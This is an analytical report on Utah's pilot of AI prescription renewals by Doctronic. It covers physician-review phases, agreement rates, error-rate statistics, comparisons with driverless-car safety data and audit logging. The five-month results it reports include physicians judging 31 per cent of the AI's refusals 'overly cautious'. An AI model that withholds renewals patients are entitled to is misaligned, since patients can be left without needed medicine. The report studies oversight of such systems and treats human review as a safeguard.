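The interview has eight parts. The AI confirms the medicine, the dose and how the patient takes it, establishes which condition it treats, and asks whether it is working. It then screens for side effects and for interactions with other medicines and supplements. Next, it asks about recent changes in the patient's health and whether any blood tests are due. Finally, it confirms allergies and asks about symptoms related to the drug or the condition.

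Suppose a woman wants to renew lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. She mentions that she feels dizzy when she stands up and that she has started taking ibuprofen for her knee. The dizziness may mean her blood pressure is now too low, and ibuprofen taken with lisinopril can harm the kidneys, so the system should escalate the case. If she forgets to mention the ibuprofen, it probably won't appear in the pharmacy records, because she bought it without a prescription.

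The system must escalate when the case is too complex, when information conflicts, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the medicine. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and send it back to a Doctronic physician. The agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity but doesn't state them, so nobody outside the company can use it to tell whether a case should have gone to a doctor.

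### Three phases

Physicians check less as the pilot advances. The signed agreement sets out the phases as follows:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month, and escalated cases every quarter |

The move from Phase 1 to Phase 2 crosses what Liu and Liu call the delegation boundary, because orders then reach the pharmacy without case-by-case approval from a doctor. A doctor who finds an unsafe renewal the next day can still call the patient. In Phase 3, doctors would not see 90 to 95 per cent of renewals unless the patient or a pharmacist raised a concern.

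Each medication group now leaves Phase 1 separately, once patients have had 250 prescriptions filled within that group and the office has approved the move. The office's FAQ records this as a change to the agreement, which counted the first 250 patients together, whatever they took. Nonalgorithmic describes the threshold differently, as 250 requests in each group.

The sources also differ on Phase 2. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check on 10 per cent of cases. The signed text requires physicians to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, and the FAQ mentions no change to that.

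Counting by group is a clear improvement on the old rule, under which 250 patients spread over 192 medicines would have averaged little more than one patient per medicine. The FAQ doesn't define the groups, but the agreement sorts its medicines into nine classes. If those are the groups, physicians would check at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group had left Phase 1. A rarely prescribed drug could still leave Phase 1 with its group without a single checked case. For example, a cardiovascular group might reach 250 with renewals for statins and lisinopril and none for sacubitril-valsartan, a heart-failure drug. Even 250 error-free cases in a group would not rule out an uncommon but serious error.

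The volume of cases is also the only number in the rule. For Phase 1, the agreement names three benchmarks: the share of requests the AI approves, the share of its decisions with which physicians agree, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical fault. Phase 2 adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and Phase 3 adds patient satisfaction and speed. The agreement gives no pass mark for any of these, and neither do the office's FAQ, its May memorandum or the state's April letter to the medical board. The FAQ says a tool ordinarily has to meet "a numeric agreement rate" before its supervision is relaxed, and that missing a benchmark stops it from advancing, but the public can't tell what rate Doctronic has to meet.

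Some of these benchmarks measure how well the business runs. A high approval rate could mean that most patients were stable, or that the AI was approving people it should have referred. An authority should collect these figures, but good scores on speed or satisfaction shouldn't count towards permission for the AI to act alone.

### What an agreement rate measures

The agreement rate is the share of decisions on which the system and a human reviewer reach the same answer. Doctronic's proposal to the state relied on an earlier study by Hayat and colleagues. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study, which compared the AI with board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations. The leading diagnosis matched in 81 per cent of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2 per cent.

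The plans could match even when the diagnoses did not, because many minor illnesses call for the same treatment. Two clinicians may disagree about which virus is causing a cough but both advise rest and fluids. Experts reviewed the cases in which the diagnoses differed and judged that the AI had performed better in 36.1 per cent of them. The AI is therefore not always at fault when the diagnoses differ, and both diagnoses can be wrong even when they agree.

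Urgent care is also a different task from renewing prescriptions. A patient with a new sore throat comes in because something is wrong, whereas someone renewing a blood-pressure tablet may feel well while their kidneys deteriorate. The main skill in renewals is noticing the few people who should not simply continue their prescription. The study is a reasonable argument for running a pilot, but it provides little evidence on whether the AI can identify those people.

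A high agreement rate is easy to reach when nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose 1,000 people ask for renewals and a careful physician would approve 950. A program that approved everybody would agree with the physician 95 per cent of the time but miss all 50 patients who needed attention. An authority therefore needs separate agreement rates for the cases the physician would hold back and those the physician would approve, as with sensitivity and specificity in a trial.

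### The first five months

In May, Utah published Doctronic's results for the first five months of the pilot. TechTarget's headline was *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Fierce Healthcare reported that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. The AI declined to renew in the other 28 per cent. Physicians thought it was right to decline in 69 per cent of the clinical escalations and "overly cautious" in the remaining 31 per cent.

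If the 69 per cent applies to all the cases that the AI declined, every 100 requests divide roughly like this:

| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 66 | 6 |
| AI did not | 19 | 9 |

On that assumption, the AI and the first physician agreed in about 85 per cent of all cases. This is lower than the 91 per cent for recommended renewals because the physicians disagreed more often with the AI's refusals. Disagreements over refusals are less dangerous, although a patient who runs out of medicine while waiting for a doctor can also be harmed.

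The company's better-known figure, 97 per cent, is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians thought appropriate. When the first physician didn't approve a renewal and asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case. Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first physician accepted 91 and queried 9, and the second sided with the AI on about 6 of those 9. The 97 per cent figure is therefore consistent with the 91 per cent figure, which counts only the first physician's approvals.

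The first reviewer's 91 per cent agreement with the AI is a fairer figure to quote than the 97 per cent reached after a second review, because the second review could only raise the rate. The second physician looked only at the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, not at the 91 renewals the first had accepted. If another physician had also reviewed those 91 and queried 5 of them, both doctors would have supported only 86 of the 100 renewals.

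In the remaining 3 per cent of cases, neither physician supported the AI. If that rate held once the system acted alone, a service that issued 100,000 renewals a year would issue about 3,000 that two doctors would have held back. Many of these might do no harm. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic classed every disagreement reported in the pilot's first three months as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. The office had received no report of a serious safety incident by then.

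Doctronic's own physicians did all the reviews behind these figures. They had professional duties and disagreed with the product fairly often, so there is no reason to dismiss their judgments. But Doctronic needed good agreement rates to advance to the next phase, and an authority should not let an applicant choose and pay the only examiners.

Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more medications in response to the overly cautious decisions. This is sensible, but it creates a new version of the system, and a less cautious version may also approve more people who should see a doctor. The agreement does not restart the count of 250 after such a change. An authority could at least require the company to run the new version on its stored cases and show how many decisions changed in each direction.

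### How often doctors agree with each other

Physicians don't always agree with one another, so nobody should expect an AI system to agree with them 100 per cent of the time. The rate at which doctors working separately agree is the human–human baseline. If two doctors agree on 90 per cent of renewals, an AI that agrees with each of them on 90 per cent is about as consistent as a third doctor. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

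The slides contain no figures for this claim, and the published five-month procedure could not have produced a fair baseline. The second physician saw only the cases that the first had queried. They disagreed on about two-thirds of these, as one would expect with the hardest cases, so the result does not show how often they would agree on ordinary ones.

A proper baseline would require two physicians to review the same random sample, including cases the AI refused. Like the graders in the IDx-DR trial, they would not see the AI's answers. They would not see each other's answers either. Suppose the physicians agree on 180 of 200 cases, which sets the baseline at 90 per cent. If the AI agrees with one of them on 176 cases and with the other on 172, its average agreement is 87 per cent, three points below the baseline.

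Even if the AI disagrees with doctors only as often as doctors disagree with each other, its mistakes could be more serious. Two doctors might differ mainly over whether a stable patient needs a check-up after nine months or twelve. The AI might agree with doctors about check-ups but occasionally overlook a pregnancy. The reviewers should therefore also grade how serious each disagreement is, as the physicians did for the NOHARM benchmark.

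### From January to September

In October 2026 the public radio station KUER published data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. According to Nonalgorithmic, Doctronic had told the state it received 2,317 renewal requests from January to September, and the AI had completed fewer than 600 of them, about a quarter.

The 600 completed cases are about 26 per cent of the 2,317 requests, far below the 72 per cent in the earlier results. The periods differ, but the more likely reason is that the percentages are shares of different groups. The 72 per cent is a share of the cases in which the AI reached a recommendation, while the 2,317 may include people who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug outside the list. If the 600 were also 72 per cent of the cases that reached a recommendation, only about 830 requests got that far and nearly 1,500 dropped out earlier,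 but the two sets of figures may not be comparable. Researchers who run clinical trials publish a count of participants at every stage so that readers don't have to guess, and an authority should demand the same of a pilot.

Why people dropped out also matters for safety. If confused or very ill patients were more likely to abandon the interview, the reviewed cases would be easier than those of the population the service is meant to help. The effect on the agreement rate would be small if most people dropped out only because of a blurred photograph.

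Physicians flagged 13 of the reviewed renewals for safety concerns, and in each case both reviewers disagreed with the AI. If the reviewed renewals were the 600 or so that the AI completed, the flagged share was slightly over 2 per cent, close to the 3 per cent in the five-month results. The company has said publicly that there were no adverse events, which is consistent with these flags because in Phase 1 a physician can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.

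The state's independent check has moved slowly. The slides for the medical board listed a third-party evaluation as already under way, and the office's FAQ says the office verifies key figures instead of accepting them. But when KUER published its story, the state was only starting to review the company's figures, with ten volunteer clinicians and no official auditor.

Fierce Healthcare published the latest statement of the pilot's phase about seven months after the launch, when it reported that the pilot was in Phase 1. Most of the list was probably still in Phase 1 in September, since KUER's figures show fewer than 600 completed renewals, and at most two groups could have passed 250 renewals each. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026. The FAQ says the office must decide on any continuation, but it doesn't record a decision. In November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service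 as open to patients.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board recommended in a letter that the state suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. Besides raising clinical objections, they complained that the state had told them about the agreement only after the system was live, and they wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every proposal before it went ahead.

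The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. Its main reason was that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was already operating at the standard of care. It added that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, that the office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, and that the board's role was advisory. It also objected, in a footnote, that the board should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting.

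Refusing to suspend the pilot was reasonable in Phase 1. A physician approved each order, so patients faced little more risk than they would with any remote prescriber, and a suspension would have stopped the collection of evidence. But the state's case that the pilot was safe relied on the physicians, and the pilot's purpose is to find out whether the AI can work without them. The American College of Physicians acknowledged the physician review in the current phase but objected to any proposal for an AI to approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

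*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a 2026 assessment in *JAMA Health Forum*, was more favorable about the design. It described the pilot's safeguards as meaningful, citing the physician review and the automatic escalation.

The board's criticism about consultation was valid. Clinical experts reviewed the drug list before launch and removed several medicines, but flecainide, the heart-rhythm drug, stayed on it. The office proposed removing it after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticised the list. The state has since set up a joint working group with the medical board, which now sees new proposals before the office approves them.

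### Health records that nobody saw

The state also had to decide whether pharmacy records and an interview were enough, or whether the AI needed each patient's full health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy weighed three options in its May 2026 memorandum: forbid renewals unless Doctronic had retrieved the patient's record or the patient had accepted a free telehealth appointment, require Doctronic to recommend both and note the patient's reason for declining, or leave the rules unchanged.

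It preferred the middle option mainly to preserve access. It cited an estimate that 22.1 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider, and these people may have no recent record to retrieve. It also noted that Utah's pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own files when they can't get a prescriber's approval. These are fair arguments, since a strict rule might exclude the patients who have the most trouble seeing a doctor.

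Two of its other arguments are weaker. One was that the list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory tests, but metformin and the thyroid drug levothyroxine are on it and, like chlorthalidone, are doubtful cases. The memorandum itself mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin and lists thyroid tests among the useful contents of a record. The other argument relied on the physician review in Phase 1, which will end if the pilot succeeds.

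Jaiswal and colleagues made the objection most sharply in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic). They found nothing in the public materials showing that the system can access laboratory results or physicians' notes.

Missing records also make the agreement rates weaker evidence that the AI's decisions are correct. In the five-month results, the physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information that the AI had gathered. If a hospital has stopped a drug and the patient doesn't mention it, the AI and the physician may both approve the renewal based on the same interview. That would count as an agreement, and more reviews of this kind would not reveal the error.

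Utah could measure the problem using patients who agree to share their records. A physician would judge each case first from the interview and the pharmacy data, then again with the full record. If the physician's judgment changed in 1 case in 200, the office's middle option would look sensible for those drugs. If it changed in 1 in 20, the state should probably require the records. The result would not be exact, because patients who share their records may differ from those who refuse, but it would be far better evidence than either side has now.

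The memorandum also covered the company's terms of service, which stated that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals under the pilot. Jaiswal and colleagues described terms that still capped damages and also required individual arbitration. In its FAQ, the state now tells patients that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

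### What Utah now asks of applicants

The office has had about 40 new proposals to consider, according to its slides for the board, and its requirements have become more specific. The process description from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells companies to expect monthly data reports and meetings, and a public report or announcement every quarter. At a minimum, the public report should give:

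- the pilot's current phase
- the date of each move to a new phase, with the benchmark results that triggered it
- the rate at which human reviewers disagreed with the AI, next to a measured rate of disagreement between humans
- a general description of the cases in which a reviewer disagreed

With reports like these, outsiders could have answered most of the open questions about Doctronic. The requirement for a measured baseline is particularly useful because it stops a company from claiming without evidence that doctors disagree too. The office should also specify how to measure the baseline, since a company could otherwise use second opinions on disputed cases only, as in the five-month results. Applicants can propose their own benchmarks, but the office and the relevant regulator have to approve them before anyone signs.

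The process description has no rule for moving a pilot back to an earlier phase when its results get worse. The office can change or end an agreement at any time, but officials who must decide case by case may hesitate, especially if patients have come to depend on the service. A rollback rule would set the response in advance. For example, a group of medicines could return to review before issue after one confirmed critical error, or after two consecutive months with an agreement rate more than five percentage points below the human baseline. A major change to the model could also trigger this review until physicians had checked a new set of cases.

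Supervised practice of this kind is still immature. Utah has a published procedure, but nobody has linked its agreement rates to patients' health, the Doctronic pilot has no public pass mark, and independent review has barely begun. An authority can already rely on physicians' review of prescriptions before they are issued as a safeguard, provided the physicians have enough time and information to disagree. It has much less reason to treat a high agreement rate from the company's own reviewers as proof that physician review is no longer needed.

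### From renewals to first prescriptions

Legion Health and August AI now run renewal pilots too. The Utah Department of Commerce describes one pilot in which a clinician reviews the first 250 requests, and any sign of suicidality, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy triggers immediate human review. The state went further in October 2026, when Nolla Health announced that it had authorisation for an AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, in a three-stage rollout (Lund, 2026, *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*). Doctors must still review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

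A renewal starts with a clinician's existing diagnosis and treatment, but Nolla's AI has to decide whether the patient has acne, how severe it is and which medicine to use. It could mistake rosacea, another facial rash, for acne, or choose a cream that is unsafe in pregnancy. The state calls this type of project a care pathway pilot and says it gets closer scrutiny. Another company in the scheme, Expect Fitness, may assess patients and deliver physical-therapy exercises. Stevens reported that the programme announced in October included therapy after childbirth.

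Acne is a sensible place to start because Nolla may treat only low-acuity cases, and only with topical medicines from an approved list, so most mistakes should be mild and easy to reverse. Nolla's performance will be harder to measure than Doctronic's, because two dermatologists who agree on the diagnosis may still prefer different treatments. A single agreement rate would mix these harmless differences with missed diagnoses. Reviewers should report agreement on diagnosis, severity and treatment separately, each with its own human baseline, and examine some patients in person to catch errors that would not appear in the AI's notes.

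## How many checked cases are enough

A pilot that has checked 250 renewals without finding a serious error has not shown that the system never makes one. A system that makes a serious error in one out of 500 decisions would still have about a 61 per cent chance of making none in 250 cases. The authority needs to know the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced the pilot's results.

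### The rule of three

Suppose every decision has the same chance, p, of containing a serious error, and that decisions are independent of one another. The chance that one decision is free of serious error is 1 − p, so the chance that n decisions in a row are all free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly reject any value of p that would make the observed result less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value that survives is the solution to:

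(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3, and:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After n clean cases, the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n.

| Clean cases | Upper limit on the error rate | Serious errors per 100,000 decisions at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
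| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The first row matches the size of Phase 1 in Utah's original agreement with Doctronic, and the second matches Phases 1 and 2 combined. The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the cases can't show that.

If reviewers find one serious error, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and with two errors it becomes 6.3. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would then take 47,000 or 63,000 cases instead of 30,000. The authority should fix the number of cases and the definition of a serious error before the count begins, because both can greatly change the answer. In Utah, physicians flagged 13 of roughly 600 renewals. The upper limit on the rate of serious errors would be 0.5 per cent if none of the 13 counted as serious, and about 3.4 per cent if all of them did.

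### Splitting the count

A limit of 0.24 per cent from 1,250 clean cases applies to the pilot's patients as a whole. If the cases divide evenly among nine classes of drug, each class has about 139 cases and a limit of about 2.2 per cent. A class with only 20 cases has a limit of about 14 per cent. The limit is also higher for small groups of clients. If a debt-claims service has prepared 1,000 claims without a serious error, but only 40 of them were for people who speak little English, its error rate for those people could be as high as 7 per cent.

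Testing many groups separately also makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. If all nine drug classes had a true error rate of 1.2 per cent, each would have a 5 per cent chance of showing no errors in 250 cases. The chance that at least one class did so would be 37 per cent.

An authority cannot demand 30,000 cases for every drug, so it can set looser limits where mistakes do little harm. A possible error rate of 1.2 per cent may be tolerable for vitamin C but not for a blood thinner.

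### Showing that a system is no worse than people

People make errors too, so the authority may care more about how the system compares with people than about its error rate alone. It can use a non-inferiority test to check whether the system is worse than people by more than a stated margin. Reviewers check one group of cases that people decided and another that the system decided, without knowing which is which.

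Suppose that people make errors in 5 per cent of cases and the authority will accept a system that is at most two percentage points worse. It wants no more than a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a system whose error rate is really 7 per cent. It also wants an 80 per cent chance, called the power of the test, of passing a system that is exactly as good as people. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the standard bell curve, and the number of cases needed in each group is:

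n = 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.02² ≈ 1,860

The two-point margin is a policy decision. Over a million decisions a year, it would permit 20,000 extra errors. Halving the margin to one point quadruples the number of cases needed, to about 7,450 in each group. The test also has no sharp cutoff, since a system with a 6 per cent error rate would still pass about a quarter of the time.

Comparing rates of serious errors takes many more cases. If people make one serious error per 1,000 decisions and the authority allows the AI system at most 0.5 more per 1,000, it needs about 63,000 cases in each group. A small pilot can therefore compare rates of ordinary mistakes but not of rare, dangerous ones.

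An agreement rate can't replace the human group, since a doctor and the system can agree and both be wrong. The authority also has to keep comparing new versions with people. If each version could be up to two percentage points worse than the one before, five updates could add ten points to the error rate without any version failing the test.

### Checking a sample after approval

Once the system acts alone, reviewers see only some of its decisions, such as the 5 to 10 per cent in Phase 3 of Utah's pilot. Suppose a service handles 2,000 renewals a month and makes one serious error per 1,000, or about two a month. If reviewers check 200 decisions at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one serious error is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent, so in most months they would see none.

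After a year the reviewers will have checked 2,400 decisions, and the chance that they have seen at least one serious error rises to 91 per cent. By then the service will have made about 24 serious errors. Random checks can measure an error rate over time, but they are a poor way to protect individual patients.

The authority can improve its chance of finding errors by directing some checks to risky cases. If half of the serious errors occur among the 10 per cent of patients who have kidney disease, checking all 200 of those patients' renewals gives a 63 per cent chance of finding an error that month. The authority still needs a random sample, because nobody can predict every kind of case in which the system will fail, and a sample of difficult cases exaggerates the overall error rate.

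### When the arithmetic fails

All these calculations assume that reviewers recognise every serious error they see. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group chose correctly only 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 46 per cent.

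Checking a prescription is a different task, so those percentages may not apply. But if reviewers catch only 46 per cent of serious errors, then after 250 cases in which they found none, the true rate could still be as high as 2.6 per cent, instead of 1.2. If they catch 20 per cent, it could be as high as 6 per cent. An authority can measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting known errors among the cases, as airport security does when it inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags. It can also have reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's, so they can't defer to it.

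Some harms appear only later. A prescription renewal can look correct the next day and still damage the patient's kidneys over three months, and a court may strike out a badly prepared claim long after the regulator has counted it as correct. The regulator could wait until a set follow-up period has passed before counting a case. With a 90-day period and 500 renewals a month, about 1,500 renewals would be waiting to be counted at any time.

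Cases may also not be independent, because a model is likely to repeat a mistake when the same circumstances recur. Suppose that 250 cases consist of 50 sets of five similar patients, and that errors within a set have a correlation of 0.5. Statisticians would divide 250 by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5, which leaves the equivalent of 83 independent cases and a limit of about 3.6 per cent. For the same reason, two companies whose products use the same underlying model can't simply add their clean cases together.

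Shared software can also cause many failures at once. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) describes how many of Waymo's driverless taxis froze and jammed major intersections during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Millions of miles driven with working traffic lights would have given little warning of this. For a prescribing service, the equivalent might be a failure of the national pharmacy records or the recall of a common drug.

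Cases checked on an old version of a system may not count toward a new one. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Zipper that driverless-car companies should "reset the odometer" on their incident data after major updates. Applied strictly, this rule would make some limits unreachable. Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, and at that pace 30,000 renewals would take about 38 years.

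Running the old and new versions on the same stored cases can preserve some of the evidence from earlier testing. If the new version changes only 120 of 10,000 earlier decisions, physicians can review those 120. If they find no new serious errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000, or 0.03 per cent, for the rate of such errors. This method works better for structured data than for stored conversations.

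### Driverless cars

Cars have by far the largest public record of an autonomous system doing licensed human work. In 2016, when that record was still small, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, how far the cars would have to drive to prove themselves. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and 77 reported injuries. Each row of the table sets a different standard, at 95 per cent confidence:

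| What the cars have to demonstrate | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Their own rate to within 20 per cent, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| A rate 20 per cent better than the human one (with 80 per cent power) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

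The figure of 275 million miles comes from applying the rule of three to the death rate for human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the public used the cars. They recommended other kinds of testing, pilot programs, and rules designed to change as evidence arrived. They noted that a non-inferiority test might need fewer miles if the cars were actually safer than human drivers.

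RAND's figure of 275 million comes from an exact formula, so it isn't affected by the objection in *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) that such estimates use the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are very few fatal crashes. Driverless Future objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. On the national figures it cites, the difference is only about 9 per cent.

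### California's permits

California lets companies build up this mileage in stages, with progressively less human supervision, as in Utah's pilot. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a driver behind the wheel, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment to the public. The Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether a company may carry paying passengers.

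In 2025 the DMV proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each testing stage for ordinary cars. Driving that far without an injury crash would rule out only injury-crash rates above 60 per million miles, about eight times the human rate Waymo uses for San Francisco. Testing over that distance can show that a company has some experience and can expose a very bad system, but the decision to grant the permit has to rest on other evidence.

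California can also withdraw a permit. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian beneath a driverless taxi from Cruise, General Motors' subsidiary. The taxi dragged her 20 feet as it moved to the kerb. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. State regulators later fined the company after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the crash, and General Motors closed it in December 2024, according to Zipper. The state did not need statistics on Cruise's average safety to act on one serious failure and a misleading account of it.

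### Waymo's record

Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas by the end of June 2026. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports that they had 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than human drivers, and 82 per cent fewer that caused any injury, a difference of 841 crashes.

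Waymo published more detailed figures for the 221 million miles its cars had driven by March. Human drivers would have had about 50 serious crashes over that distance on the same kinds of streets, and Waymo's cars had about 3. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The company adjusts the human rates for the areas where its cars drive most and counts crashes regardless of fault.

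Splitting these figures by city weakens them, as splitting by drug class does. In Los Angeles the cars had no serious crash in 52 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 8. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have no serious crash over that distance less than once in 1,000 times. Waymo (2026) also reports no serious crash in Atlanta, but the cars drove only 5.4 million miles there, and human drivers would have had only about 1.2. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would match that result 30 per cent of the time.

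Independent support also comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that examined about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the underlying rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than human drivers'.

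To make the comparison fair, the institute's researchers had to judge which of 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and they kept 22 per cent. Companies report scrapes that most drivers would never mention, while around half of all human drivers' crashes and a third of their injury crashes go unreported. A licensing authority would face the same problem if it compared a prescribing system that logs every decision with doctors whose errors mostly go unrecorded. Unless the authority checked both equally closely, the system could look worse than it is.

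Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the other companies because they do not. An authority that requires reports of incidents should also require the number of decisions the system made.

Waymo's results also depend on the conditions in which its cars operate. Staff can advise the cars remotely, and Zipper reports that the full extent of this help is unknown. The cars have mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. For about half of their miles in California, they carry no passenger, so fewer people are inside who could be hurt.

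### What fatal crashes leave undecided

Waymo's headline figure combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show whether the cars kill fewer people. In their first 127 million miles or so, the cars were involved in two fatal crashes, though not directly responsible for either. Zipper quotes a researcher who divided the miles by the deaths and got a worse rate than the American average of one death per 80 million miles. Two events are too few to support that conclusion. The 95 per cent range runs from one fatal crash per 18 million miles to one per 520 million, so the true rate could be several times worse or better than the human average.

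With counts this small, a single crash can change the result. In July 2026, a report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of serious and fatal crashes at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) attributes one-third of the statistical case to one crash, in which a Tesla hit a line of stopped traffic at 98 miles per hour and one of the struck cars bumped an empty Waymo. Leaving that crash out would lower the ratio to about 1. *Man dies after being hit by car* (CBS News, 2026) describes another crash that is hard to classify. In Dallas in August 2026, a car struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

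The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* treats a serious-injury rate about one-tenth of the human one as settling the question. That rate is strong evidence that the cars are safer overall on the streets where they drive, and near-fatal crashes have much in common with fatal ones. But the proportion of serious crashes that are fatal could differ between Waymos and human-driven cars. One engineering professor suggested to Zipper that passengers in driverless taxis may be less likely to wear seat belts.

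Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that Waymo would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it matches a rate of one per 100 million miles. After two fatal crashes, the same calculation gives about 630 million miles, provided there are no more. Koopman later estimated that a clear comparison with human drivers would take 2 billion miles. At its June 2026 pace of a little over 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that total in about eight years, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing. Waymo's director of safety research agreed in January that the company did not yet have enough miles to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

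Even 2 billion miles would cover many software versions. A version in use for three months would drive about 52 million miles at the June pace. Human drivers would have about 12 serious crashes over that distance, so a fall to 1 or 2 would be clear. But they would have less than one fatal crash, so a version with no fatal crashes would show little. An authority that wants an answer before the next update therefore has to count something more common than deaths. For prescriptions, it could count serious errors that reviewers confirm, whether or not the patient came to harm.

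## Logs, version records and incident reports

An audit log is a time-stamped record of what a system received, did and decided, which the company keeps so that other people can check it. Physicians who review a sample of decisions each month need this record, and so does a patient who complains in October about a renewal issued in March.

Investigators use the log to reconstruct a single decision, and analysts use it to notice a decline across thousands. The log can also prove which version of the system made a decision. This matters when a company answers a complaint by blaming a different version, or when testers and the company disagree about what was tested, as happened with Doctronic.

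Suppose a company runs two versions side by side while it introduces an update. The old version refers 140 of 500 patients to a physician, and the new one refers 95 of 500. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in 1,000 comparisons. The new version may be missing patients who need a physician, or it may be making fewer unnecessary referrals. Physicians would have to read the cases to find out which. Nobody would notice the difference if the log didn't record which version handled each patient.

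### One renewal, field by field

In this invented case, a woman renews lisinopril, the blood-pressure drug that can harm the kidneys when taken with ibuprofen. Three weeks later she is in hospital with damaged kidneys. The log has nine fields:

| Field | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| Client input | Photo of the label; "I've been taking ibuprofen for my knee" |
| Records retrieved | Pharmacy query at 10:03, no newer prescription; no health record |
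| System version | Version 41, with the dates of its model, code and drug-interaction list |
| Instructions | The full text that the developer gave the model |
| Tool actions | Interaction check at 10:06 on "lisinopril" only, nothing found; order sent to the pharmacy at 10:09 |
| Output | 90-day renewal, and the message to the patient |
| Rule triggered | Drug on permitted list: passed. Interaction warning: not triggered |
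| Human override | None; a physician approved the renewal after 40 seconds |
| Later outcome | Day 22: hospital reports kidney injury |

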